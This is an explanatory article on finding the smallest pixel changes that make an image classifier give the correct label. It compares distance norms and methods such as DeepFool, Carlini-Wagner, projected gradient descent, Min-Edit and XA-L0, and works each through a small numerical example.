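# Correcting an image classifier's wrong predictions with minimal pixel changes

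## What does it mean to correct a prediction by changing the image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. When a classifier gets a picture wrong and the right label is known, a second program can search for the smallest change to the picture that leads the classifier to give the right label. The altered picture is a counterfactual, a case that did not occur but is close to the one that did, and for which the prediction is correct. Security researchers and researchers who try to explain automated decisions both run such searches, for different purposes and under different names.

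In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and picked out images that the network got wrong. One was a badly written 5 that the network classified as a 3.

### Pixels, scores and labels

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, x. An MNIST image has 28 rows and 28 columns of pixels, so x contains 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel. The classifier is a function f that turns x into a list of scores, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. For the 5 misread as a 3, f₃(x) is the highest of the ten scores, and f₅(x) is lower, perhaps only slightly.

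Now suppose that someone alters the image little by little until the score for 5 equals the score for 3. If these are the two highest scores, the image is on the decision boundary between the two labels, and a slight further change in the same direction flips the prediction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reports that in experiments with *DeepFool*, a 2015 method for finding the nearest boundary, almost all test images were very close to a boundary of the common neural networks.

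The input gradient shows how to change the image by giving, for each pixel, the rate at which a score changes as that pixel changes. If the score for 3 is 0.10 higher than the score for 5, and this gap shrinks by 0.5 per unit of brightness added to one pixel, then brightening that pixel by 0.2 should close the gap. In a neural network the rate shifts as the image changes, so this estimate is only approximate, and most methods recompute the gradient after each small step. Many use the gradient of a loss instead of a score, where a loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from a chosen label.

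### The size of a change

The perturbation is the array of differences between the changed image and the original. Finding the smallest one requires a measure of size, and four are in common use. They are easiest to compare on a four-pixel image, such as one with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.0). Perturbation A darkens the second pixel by 0.3 and brightens the third by 0.4. Perturbation B changes every pixel by 0.25, brightening three and darkening one.

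| Measure | What it computes | A: (0, −0.3, 0.4, 0) | B: (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A is the smaller change by L0 and L1, B is smaller by L∞, and the two are equal by L2. So "the smallest change" is only defined once someone has chosen a norm, or measure of size. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change doubles the other three values but leaves L0 the same.) The choice also affects what the result looks like. L0 and L1 favour a few strong alterations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes L∞ as giving every pixel the same limit and letting all of them change by up to that amount. This tends to produce a faint haze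 over the whole picture.

None of the four measures accounts for where the changed pixels lie. All four values are the same whether the changes form one pen stroke or the same amounts are scattered across the image as specks, though a person would call the first a redrawn digit and the second dirt. Carlini and Wagner used three of these measures (L0, L2 and L∞) because earlier work had, and left constructing a better one as an open research question.

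### Which label was right, before and after

A counterfactual image is an image changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. This definition doesn't specify whether the classifier's label is correct before the change or after it, so there are four possible combinations.

| Label of the original | Label of the changed image | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | A 5, read as 5. After a faint change it still looks like a 5 and the classifier reads 3. | adversarial example |
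| wrong | right | A 5, read as 3. After the change the classifier reads 5. | corrective counterfactual |
| right | right | A 5, read as 5. Someone redraws it until it is a 3, and the classifier reads 3. | counterfactual image that follows a real change of digit |
| wrong | wrong | A 5, read as 3. After the change the classifier reads 8. | adversarial example that starts from an error |

Researchers disagreed for some years over whether the definitions of counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples should include the true label. Browne and Swift (2020) argued in *Semantics and explanation* that the two are formally equivalent, since both come from the problem of changing the output while altering the input as little as possible. Freiesleben (2020) responded in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* with a thought experiment about a classifier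 that is never wrong. One can still take a 3 and look for the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, so counterfactuals exist. But that image really is a 9, so adversarial examples do not exist. Freiesleben concluded that the two differ because an adversarial example must be misclassified. The argument seems sound, and it also implies that a perfect classifier would have no corrective counterfactuals, because it makes no errors to correct.

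*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) built on this. The paper studies recourse, which it defines as a change that would win a person a better decision, such as a loan. Recourse is non-adversarial if the changed input is close to the original, receives a different label, and deserves that label. The definition was meant for applicants whose circumstances really improve, so that the true label changes along with the prediction. A misclassified 5 whose prediction has been corrected also meets all three conditions, although only the prediction changed, because the digit was always a 5. It would meet them even if the perturbation were an invisible speckle, so meeting the conditions does not guarantee that the change has anything to do with fives.

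Freiesleben made a further distinction, which he thought less important. A counterfactual in his sense must be the closest image available, while an adversarial example need only be sufficiently close. He required the closest because a looser search can include changes that have no effect on the prediction. If a rejected loan applicant sees an alternative in which both her salary and gender differ, she will think gender was a cause even if the classifier ignores it. In an image, the unnecessary changes would be to pixels that made no difference to the prediction, and requiring the smallest change guards against them.

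### Three senses of "correct"

In the plainest sense, correcting a prediction by changing the image means that the classifier gives the changed image its true label, while the classifier itself stays the same. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) contrasts this with training, which adjusts the classifier's weights to fit the data, whereas the search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. A classifier that misread a 5 as a 3 will therefore still misread the original image. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that owes the sender €5 whenever its digit reader sends a letter astray. Finding a corrected copy of the scan afterwards would not save the service any of that money.

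Correction in this sense also normally requires knowing the true label in advance, because the search needs a target. Delaney and colleagues told the people in their experiment both the network's label, 3, and the correct label, 5, before asking them to edit the image. But anyone who knows that the digit is a 5 already has the right prediction and does not need a changed image to obtain it. The same problem arises with only two classes. Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, tested their method on a classifier that had to tell 8 from 3. Any change of label there corrects a wrong answer, but someone still has to know that the answer was wrong, which amounts to knowing the true label. With ten classes, knowing that the answer was wrong is not enough, since the nearest different label to a misread 5 may well be 8.

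Second, a correction might show why the prediction was wrong, but a right label on the changed image does not establish that it does. In one pair of digits that Freiesleben reproduces, the change that separates a 6 from a 5 is concentrated in the lower-left line, where a person would look. In another, a few random dots around a 0 make the classifier label it a 5. Only the first change shows a person anything recognisable about digits, although both alter the prediction.

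The smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label shows where the classifier is sensitive, which overlaps with what drove the original decision but is not the same. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues argue that because this perturbation points straight at the nearest decision boundary, the features that dominate it must also have contributed substantially to the original classification. But in a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, a pixel with value 0 contributes nothing to the score, yet the smallest perturbation will change it heavily if its weight is large. It is even less safe to infer that the pixels a correction leaves alone didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part in the decision, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the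 dependencies.

In the most ambitious sense, correcting a prediction means improving the classifier itself, so that it classifies this 5 and others like it correctly from now on. This requires changing the weights, normally through further training. A corrected image might be used in that training or help show what is missing from the data, but finding the image doesn't change the classifier.

### From attack to explanation

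The search for minimal pixel changes began as a way to make classifiers fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the resulting images. The direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, but the network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise more than ten times as strong, which made them hardly readable.

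Their formula takes an image and a target label, and it doesn't require the classifier's original prediction to be right. If the image is a 5 that the classifier misread and the target is 5, the same formula describes a correction, although their experiments turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) also dropped the target and looked for the smallest change that alters the predicted label to any other label. Their definition does not use the true label. They measured a network's robustness by averaging the perturbation size over a whole set of test images, and GoogLeNet, one of the networks they tested on photographs, had a test error of 31.3%. Read literally, their formula therefore counts many changes to images the network had already misclassified as "fooling" it, though some of those changes may have corrected the label.

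Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to explanation. They wanted to tell people such as rejected loan applicants what would have had to be different, without exposing how the system worked. Their model came from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who had analysed "if A had been so, B would have been so" by asking whether B holds in the closest possible world where A holds. Wachter and colleagues saw that finding this world by computer was an optimisation problem that research on adversarial examples had already solved, and they called *DeepFool*'s perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Their own examples used tables of law students' grades and diabetes data, not images. They observed that adversarial images appear to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they thought that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers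 could describe that space better.

From 2018 on, several groups, including one working on network intrusion detection, started the search from inputs that a classifier had got wrong. They did so because, as Chapman-Rounds and colleagues remark, the cases that call for an explanation are often those that the classifier has got wrong, or that someone suspects it has.

Meanwhile, theorists confirmed how close the two lines of work are. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular explanation and attack methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. Leemann and colleagues then compared three methods of each kind on four sets of tabular records, using a simple model built from held-out data in place of a panel of human experts. This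 model often accepted changes from *DeepFool*, an attack, more readily than changes from the explanation method of Wachter and colleagues, partly because the attacks made larger changes and so went further past the boundary. The accuracy and robustness of the classifier often mattered more than whether a method was designed to attack or to explain. Those tables had a modest number of columns, though, while an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels that a search can change to cross the boundary in unexpected ways.

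## How is the smallest correcting change computed?

Finding the smallest change that leads the network to read the misclassified 5 as a 5 is an optimisation problem. Let x be the misclassified image, y its true label and δ the perturbation. There is one quantity to minimise, and there are two conditions:

- minimise ‖δ‖, the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm;
- the true label must come out on top, so f_y(x + δ) ≥ f_k(x + δ) for every other label k;
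- every pixel must stay in range, so 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for each pixel i.

Carlini and Wagner state the same problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, except that they aim for a wrong label. At the exact solution, the classifier normally scores the correct label y and some other label equally, so a usable correction has to go slightly past that tie.

### Turning the condition into a penalty

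The condition on the label is hard to work with directly, because the label jumps from 3 to 5 at the decision boundary and gives no hint beforehand of which way to go. Most methods replace it with a penalty that shrinks gradually, and minimise a sum:

‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ)

Here h is the penalty and c is a positive weight. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and chose the score gap, which is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, or zero if the target label scores highest. For the misread 5, h starts at f₃ − f₅ and falls to zero at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner computed the gap from the network's raw scores, not from the probabilities derived from them. The target label's probability hardly responds to small changes in the image while the network is confident of another label, then rises steeply near the boundary, so no single value of c suits the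 whole search.

The weight c sets how much extra perturbation the search will accept to close the gap by a given amount. If c is too small, the search leaves the image nearly unchanged and the label wrong. If c is too large, the first steps close the gap as fast as possible, regardless of how large the perturbation becomes. In tests on MNIST, the search rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. The method therefore looks for the smallest c that works by trying a value, running the whole search, and raising or lowering c depending on whether it succeeded. In a comparison of penalties, this took 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 steps per image. The smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0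 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing c in advance makes the search faster, but then c is not adjusted for each image.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The simplest way to ensure this is to clip any value outside the range to 0 or 1 after each step, although this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which stays within the range for any value of v, and search over v. The result must still be rounded to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. When the changes are very small, rounding can undo some of them, so Carlini and Wagner then run a further search that adjusts one pixel at a time.

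### The linear case, worked through

If the scores are linear in the pixels, a formula gives the smallest correcting change, so no search is needed. For the four-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1), let g(x) be the score of the true class minus the score of the predicted class, with g(x) = w·x − 0.45 and weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, 1). Then g(x) = −0.5, so the predicted class scores 0.5 higher than the true class. Adding δ to the image changes g by w·δ, the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. The two scores tie when w·δ = 0.5, and the norm used to measure δ determines which solution is smallest.

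For the L2 norm, only the part of δ parallel to w affects the score. Any part perpendicular to w makes δ longer without changing the score, so the smallest δ must be a multiple of w. Since w·w = 4 + 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 6.25, the multiple is 0.5 / 6.25 = 0.08.

For L∞, if no pixel may change by more than ε, g rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 4.5ε, so the smallest correcting ε is 0.5 / 4.5, or about 0.111.

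For L1, each unit of change affects the score most at the pixel with the largest absolute weight. Here that is the first pixel, with weight 2, and raising it by 0.25 is enough.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.16, −0.08, 0.04, 0.08) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| L∞ | (0.111, −0.111, 0.111, 0.111) | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| L1 | (0.25, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

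All three keep the pixels in range and stop exactly at the tie. Minimizing the number of changed pixels (L0) doesn't give a unique answer, because any of three single-pixel changes reaches the tie: raising the first pixel by 0.25, lowering the second by 0.5, or raising the fourth by 0.5. Changing only the third pixel doesn't work, because it would have to rise by 1.0 to 1.5, which is out of range.

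If we read these perturbations as explanations of the error, each gives a different one. Under L1, the error comes from the first pixel alone. Under L∞, all four pixels contribute equally, and under L2 they contribute to different degrees. The classifier, the image and the error are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the norm. The L2 perturbation is also awkward as an explanation because it is always a multiple of w, whatever the image, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. If a linear classifier misread a hundred 5s as 3s, the hundred corrections would differ only in strength.

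The choice of distance matters just as much for tables of records. Wachter and colleagues took a law student with a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39, for whom a small network predicted slightly above-average first-year grades, and computed the closest record for which it would predict exactly average grades. With race held fixed and distance measured in raw units, that record had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Once they scaled each difference by how much that quantity varies between students, the closest record had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.

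Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three existing attacks on real image networks in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limiting the L1 size of the change. They also capped how far any one colour value could move, to stop the attacks from concentrating on a few values. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of at most 32 brightness levels out of 255 kept a median of 97% of the successes. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

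Their attacks had to stay within a budget but did not have to be minimal, so the capped changes may be somewhat larger in L1 than the uncapped minimum. In the four-pixel image, with a cap of 0.2, the first pixel rises by 0.2, the second or fourth changes by 0.1 to cover the rest, and the total change goes from 0.25 to 0.3. It seems, then, that other pixels can often replace the few an L1 search picks out with little increase in the total change, so those few are not necessarily the only ones that mattered.

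### DeepFool: solving the linear problem again and again

In a deep network the input gradient takes the place of w, though only close to the current image, so *DeepFool*, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. For two classes it works as follows:

1. Compute the score gap g and its gradient ∇g at the current image.
2. Move by |g| / ‖∇g‖² times ∇g, which is the linear L2 answer (for a gap that has to rise).
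3. If the label has not changed, go back to step 1 from the new image.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it.

Suppose an image has a single pixel, now at 0.2, and the tie is at 0.6. If the gap is g(x) = 0.16 − (1 − x)², the slope flattens as x rises, so each linear step falls short of the tie. The steps are 0.3, 0.09 and about 0.01, which bring the pixel to just under 0.6. Multiplying the total change by 1.02 then moves the pixel to about 0.608, on the correct side of the tie.

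If the gap is x² − 0.36 instead, the slope gets steeper as x increases, so the first step is too long. It moves the pixel by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1.0. The label has changed, so the procedure stops, with a perturbation twice as large as necessary. Searching back along the line between the original and the result would find the crossing at 0.6, but the published algorithm doesn't include this search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the procedure is greedy and may not reach the optimum, though they believed that its perturbations were good approximations.

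With more than two classes, the original algorithm computes the linear distance to every other label's boundary at each step and moves towards the nearest, since crossing any one boundary changes the prediction. A correction requires the true label to score higher than every other label. If the network labels a 5 as a 3, the score for 5 has to exceed all nine others, and the score for 8 may rise above both while 5 is overtaking 3. Computing only the step from 3 towards 5 may therefore not be enough. At each step, the search has to compare the true label with whichever label currently leads, and continue until the true label has the highest score.

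The method also works for other norms. For L∞, each step moves every pixel by |g| divided by the sum of the absolute gradient values, in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in the four-pixel example.

### Min-Edit: squared error plus distance

The method that Wachter and colleagues proposed for explanations, which later work on images calls Min-Edit, keeps the penalised form but uses different ingredients. It minimises

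c · (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

where x′ is the changed image, f is the output of interest, t is the value wanted for it and d is a distance. The search starts from a random x′ and reduces the sum with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. Then it raises c and solves again, until f(x′) is close enough to t. Wachter and colleagues repeat the whole procedure from several random starts and keep the best result.

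For d they suggest an L1 distance that divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their own median. Changes to features that vary a lot therefore count for less. They favour L1 partly because a change to only a few features is easier to communicate. If a pixel has the same value in more than half of the images, as pixels near the edge of MNIST images do, its median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Anyone applying the formula to digits has to set a lower limit on the deviation or use plain L1.

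Min-Edit's error term is squared, so it becomes tiny near the target, and closing the last of the gap would reduce it by less than it would add to the distance. In the four-pixel example, with g as the output, a target of 0 and plain L1 distance, no pixel changes until c exceeds 0.5. At c = 1, the first pixel rises by 0.125 and closes half the gap. Closing 95% of it takes c = 10, and even c = 100 leaves 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's penalty avoids this problem because it shrinks in proportion to the gap, and with squared L2 distance it reaches the tie exactly for any c from 0.16 upwards. Min-Edit's target must therefore lie some way past the tie for the label to change.

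This also qualifies the equivalence between explanation and attack methods mentioned earlier. For a linear score and squared L2 distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that Wachter's objective gives the perturbation m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²), where m is the gap to the target and λ is a weight on the distance (equivalent to 1/c). This matches the *DeepFool* step only in the limit as λ goes to zero, because any positive λ makes the perturbation too short. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that a particular positive λ makes the two equal, but in the four-pixel example that value closes only 84% of the gap.

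### Signed-gradient steps within a budget

Another approach limits the size of the change in advance and searches within that limit for an image the classifier labels correctly. It adapts projected gradient descent, a standard attack that computes the loss for the true label, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. After each step, the attack clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε.

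To correct a prediction, one subtracts the step instead of adding it. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, write the update as

x_next = Π( x_now − α · sign(∇L(x_now, y′)) )

Here L is the classification loss for the target label y′, α is the step size and Π is the cutting-back operation. The sign is negative because the step is meant to lower the loss for the target label, whereas the attack raises the loss for the true label. For a misclassified image, y′ is the true label, so the correction is the attack step with its sign reversed.

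In the four-pixel example with α = 0.02, each step moves all four pixels by 0.02 and closes 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09 of the gap. Five steps close 0.45, and the sixth crosses the boundary with a change of 0.12 per pixel, close to the minimum of 0.111. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the search fails however long it runs. With ε = 0.15, it succeeds. But if it runs for a fixed number of steps without checking the label, as in the version Qiao and colleagues describe, it continues until it reaches the budget and returns a change of 0.15. Getting a small correction therefore requires trying several budgets and keeping the smallest one that works.

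Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, so a pixel that barely affects the score changes as much as the most important one. This is right for L∞, which allows every pixel to change by up to ε, but it means the perturbation does not show which pixels contributed most to the correction.

Many small steps work far better than one big step because the gradient changes along the way. Carlini and Wagner tested both on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, by trying to change each image's prediction to a randomly chosen wrong label. A single signed step, whatever its length, succeeded for 2% of the images, while repeated small steps succeeded for 99%.

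### Why the result is only an upper bound

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that, for a deep network, the minimisation has no closed-form solution and the distance any solver returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. Suppose a search finds a corrected 5 at an L2 distance of 1.4. The smallest correction is then no larger than 1.4, but the search may have missed one at 0.9. Ruling this out would require a proof that every image within 0.9 keeps its wrong label, and none of the three methods includes such a proof.

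*DeepFool*'s changes can be much larger than necessary. On ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.91, while Carlini and Wagner's search changed the label with an average of 0.32. On MNIST the averages were 2.11 and 1.36. Carlini and Wagner's searches typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 methods. These results come from attacks, but corrections use the same methods, so there is no reason to expect their distances to be more exact.

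A gradient search moves downhill from its starting point, and it fails mainly by getting stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than everything close by but not necessarily the best overall. Restarting from other points reduces the risk. Carlini and Wagner pick random starting points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance of the closest solution so far. Wachter and colleagues see an advantage in the different minima and suggest offering them together as a diverse set of explanations. That is reasonable for a loan applicant who wants options. But someone who wants to know why a 5 was classified as a 3 can get different pixels from two runs of the same program on the same image, only because the random starting points differed.

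Long steps can jump past a nearby crossing, while short ones may use up the available computation before reaching it. With L∞ the search can also oscillate, because the norm depends only on the largest change. When Carlini and Wagner minimised it directly, the search kept alternating between two pixels, reducing the change to one while the change to the other grew. They instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

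Since nobody knows the true minimum, researchers judge solvers against each other. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the tested methods. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the shortest perturbation found by any attack in a pool, since different solvers, or even different settings of one solver, may return different answers. This gives a tighter upper bound on the minimum, but not necessarily the minimum itself.

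Their attacks are also easier than a correction. When Scionis and colleagues aim a run at a particular label, they do so only to guide the search and accept any wrong label found on the way. A correction has to reach the true label, which should require a larger change the further down the network's ranking that label is. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet attacks, the average L2 length of the change was 0.32 for the easiest label to reach, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the least likely.

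### How far past the boundary to go

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that if a corrected image only just crosses the boundary, any further slight change, such as rounding the pixels or saving the picture in a compressed format, may reverse the new label. Carlini and Wagner therefore included a confidence margin, κ, in their penalty. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for attacks and defences, defines the penalty so that it reaches zero only when the target label's score exceeds every other score by at least κ.

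In the four-pixel example, the L2 length becomes (0.5 + κ) / 2.5. With κ = 0 it is 0.2, and with κ = 0.5 it doubles to 0.4. A margin makes the new label more stable but requires a larger change, so the size of the "smallest correction" depends on the user's choice of κ. Average correction sizes from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same margin and the same norm. In a linear classifier, the margin only lengthens the perturbation, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its allowed range. In a deep network, it can also affect which pixels change, because the gradient may point in a different direction on the far side of the boundary.

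### When there is no gradient to follow

These methods require access to the network's gradients. An online classifier may return only scores or labels, and some classifiers, such as those built from decision trees, have no useful gradient. If scores are available, one can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time slightly and recording how the scores change. That takes 784 extra queries per step for an MNIST digit and about 268,000 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

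Chapman-Rounds and colleagues get around this by first training a neural network, the surrogate, to reproduce the classifier's outputs on a set of inputs. They then freeze the surrogate and train a second network that takes an input and produces a perturbation for it. The training rewards perturbations that flip the surrogate's label and penalises large ones, using gradients from the surrogate rather than the original classifier. Once trained, the second network produces a perturbation in a single pass, with no search for each image.

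The faster method is somewhat less accurate. It uses the same weight on length for every image, so it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest correction for each one. Its training targets are the opposite of the classifier's labels, which is enough for a correction only when there are two classes. The perturbation also crosses the surrogate's boundary, which may differ from the classifier's. Querying the real classifier once with the changed image shows whether the correction worked. If it didn't, a slightly longer perturbation may work, which another query can check.

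## How can the change be kept to a few connected pixels or regions?

The searches described so far limit how large a correction is, but not where in the image it falls. A corrected image of a 5 may have faint changes in most of its 784 pixels, which nobody can interpret as an explanation. A correction confined to one stretch of a pen stroke would be much easier to understand. Researchers have tried to get such corrections by penalising scattered changes, altering whole patches at once, and copying regions from another image.

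### Why counting pixels is not enough

The most direct approach is to minimise L0, the number of changed pixels, but a gradient search can't do this. A pixel counts as one change whether it moves by 0.001 or by 0.9, so the count drops only when the pixel returns exactly to its original value. The alternative is to try different sets of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs, about 80 million triples and roughly 2 × 10²² sets of ten. For each set, the search still has to look for brightness values that correct the prediction.

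For a linear classifier, it is easy to find the fewest pixels to change. In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the gap to close was 0.5. The first pixel can rise by 0.8 and has weight 2, so it can contribute up to 1.6, while the others can contribute at most 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9. Taking pixels in order from the largest possible contribution until they cover the gap always gives a smallest set. In a neural network, however, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Two pixels that together join a broken stroke may each have no effect alone, so a ranking of single pixels would miss them.

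Many methods therefore minimise L1 instead, which is tractable and tends to leave most pixels unchanged. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a photograph of a dung beetle that the network had misclassified, with the correct class as the target. The L1 search changed few pixels, but it turned single pixels extreme, unnatural colours, from which a person would learn nothing about beetles. An L2 search spread its changes into the background.

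They settled on a norm between L1 and L2, called L1.5, which raises each absolute change to the power 1.5, adds the results and raises the sum to the power 2/3. In the four-pixel example, the smallest correction by this measure is (0.198, −0.049, 0.012, 0.049). The first pixel changes 16 times as much as the third. Under L2 it changes four times as much, and under L1 it is the only pixel that changes.

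### Searching with L1.5

Boreiko and colleagues set a maximum L1.5 distance from the original image (50 for ImageNet photographs) and search within it for the image with the highest probability for the target label. The search keeps raising that probability after the label has changed, so the result is not the smallest correction.

Projected gradient descent, described earlier, has to bring the image back within the limit after every step, and no efficient way of doing that is available for L1.5. Their method, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, avoids the problem:

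1. Compute the gradient of the target label's log-probability at the current image x.
2. Find the allowed image s that would raise the log-probability most if the gradient were the same everywhere.
3. Move part of the way towards it, to (1 − γ)x + γs, and start again.

Any mixture of two allowed images is also allowed, so the search stays within the permitted region. Earlier versions ignored the pixel range in step 2 and clipped the values afterwards. Boreiko and colleagues derived an exact solution that respects the range and adjust the step size γ during the run. They use 75 steps from each of five starting points.

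Eighteen machine-learning researchers then judged the results for 94 images. They found the changes "subtle, yet understandable" in 49.1% of cases for L1.5, 41.5% for L2 and 34.7% for L1. They judged the images realistic in 38.2%, 33.8% and 23.5% of cases, respectively. L1.5 had no advantage over L2 in introducing meaningful features of the target class (63.1% against 64.0%). Overall, L1.5 clearly improved on L1 but only modestly on L2, and most of the images still did not look realistic.

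The method also needs a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because on an ordinary network the same search reached high confidence without adding anything recognisable. The resistant network classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. These corrections therefore explain the errors of a less accurate classifier than most people would use.

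### XA-L0: making scattered changes expensive

Like the other norms, L1.5 ignores where the changed pixels lie. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, designed a penalty that takes position into account, which they call explainability-aware L0, or XA-L0. Starting from a misclassified image, they minimise

hinge + λ₁ · XA-L0 + λ₂ · ‖δ‖²

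where δ is the perturbation, its size is measured by L2, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

The hinge is the probability of the leading wrong label minus that of the true label. Carlini and Wagner penalise the same gap, but in raw scores. If the network gives the misread 5 a probability of 0.70 for 3 and 0.25 for 5, the hinge is 0.45. Like their penalty, it can include a margin. Because it uses probabilities, it probably barely responds to small changes while the network is confident of the wrong label.

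To replace the count, Kuriabov and colleagues convert the absolute change d in each pixel into a number between 0 and 1:

s(d) = 2 / (1 + e^(−10d)) − 1

An unchanged pixel counts as 0, a change of 0.05 as 0.24, a change of 0.1 as 0.46 and a change of 0.5 as 0.99. Large changes count as nearly 1 each, as in L0, but the count rises gradually for small changes, which gives the search a gradient to follow.

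The penalty is then a sum over pairs of pixels. Each term is the product of the pair's two values of s, weighted by 1 − exp(−r²/8), where r is the distance between the pixels. The weight is 0.12 for direct neighbours, 0.39 for pixels two apart and 0.96 for pixels five apart. Counting each pair once, the penalty is about 0.9 for four fully changed pixels in a two-by-two block and about 6 for four scattered far apart.

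This term penalises pairs of changed pixels that are far apart, rather than counting changed pixels. A single changed pixel adds nothing because it has no pair, while ten widely scattered pixels add about 45 and twenty add about 190. Two compact groups that are far apart also get a large penalty, since every pixel in one forms a distant pair with every pixel in the other. That could matter for a 5 read as a 3. A 5 has a stroke at the upper left that a 3 lacks, and a 3 has one at the upper right, so a person might well erase one and draw the other, but the penalty favours a correction in one place.

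For photographs, the penalty takes a different form. An edge detector estimates how likely each pixel is to lie on an edge, and each pixel gets a weight that is low on or near edges and high inside smooth areas. The penalty is the sum of these weights times s(d). Kuriabov and colleagues, who use this version, argue that people notice edges and that changing them is more likely to alter an object's shape. The penalty favors changes near edges, but it has no terms for pairs of pixels, so it doesn't require those changes to be connected. Twenty pixels scattered along different edges can receive as small a penalty as twenty in a row.

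The optimiser leaves many tiny changes, so a final step restores every pixel whose change is no larger than a cut-off. For photographs, the program tries cut-offs from 1 to 10 brightness levels out of 255 and keeps the largest that leaves the label correct. Kuriabov and colleagues call the result a "minimal sufficient correction", although trying ten cut-offs doesn't show that all the remaining changes are necessary.

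### How well XA-L0 worked

Kuriabov and colleagues compare their method, XA-L0, with a plain L0 penalty and with CEM, an earlier contrastive explanation method, on five misclassified MNIST digits. Raising λ₁ from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the number of changed pixels, and raising the cut-off removed isolated specks. The changes from XA-L0 stayed on or near the pen strokes, while those from the other two methods were less coherent or more extensive.

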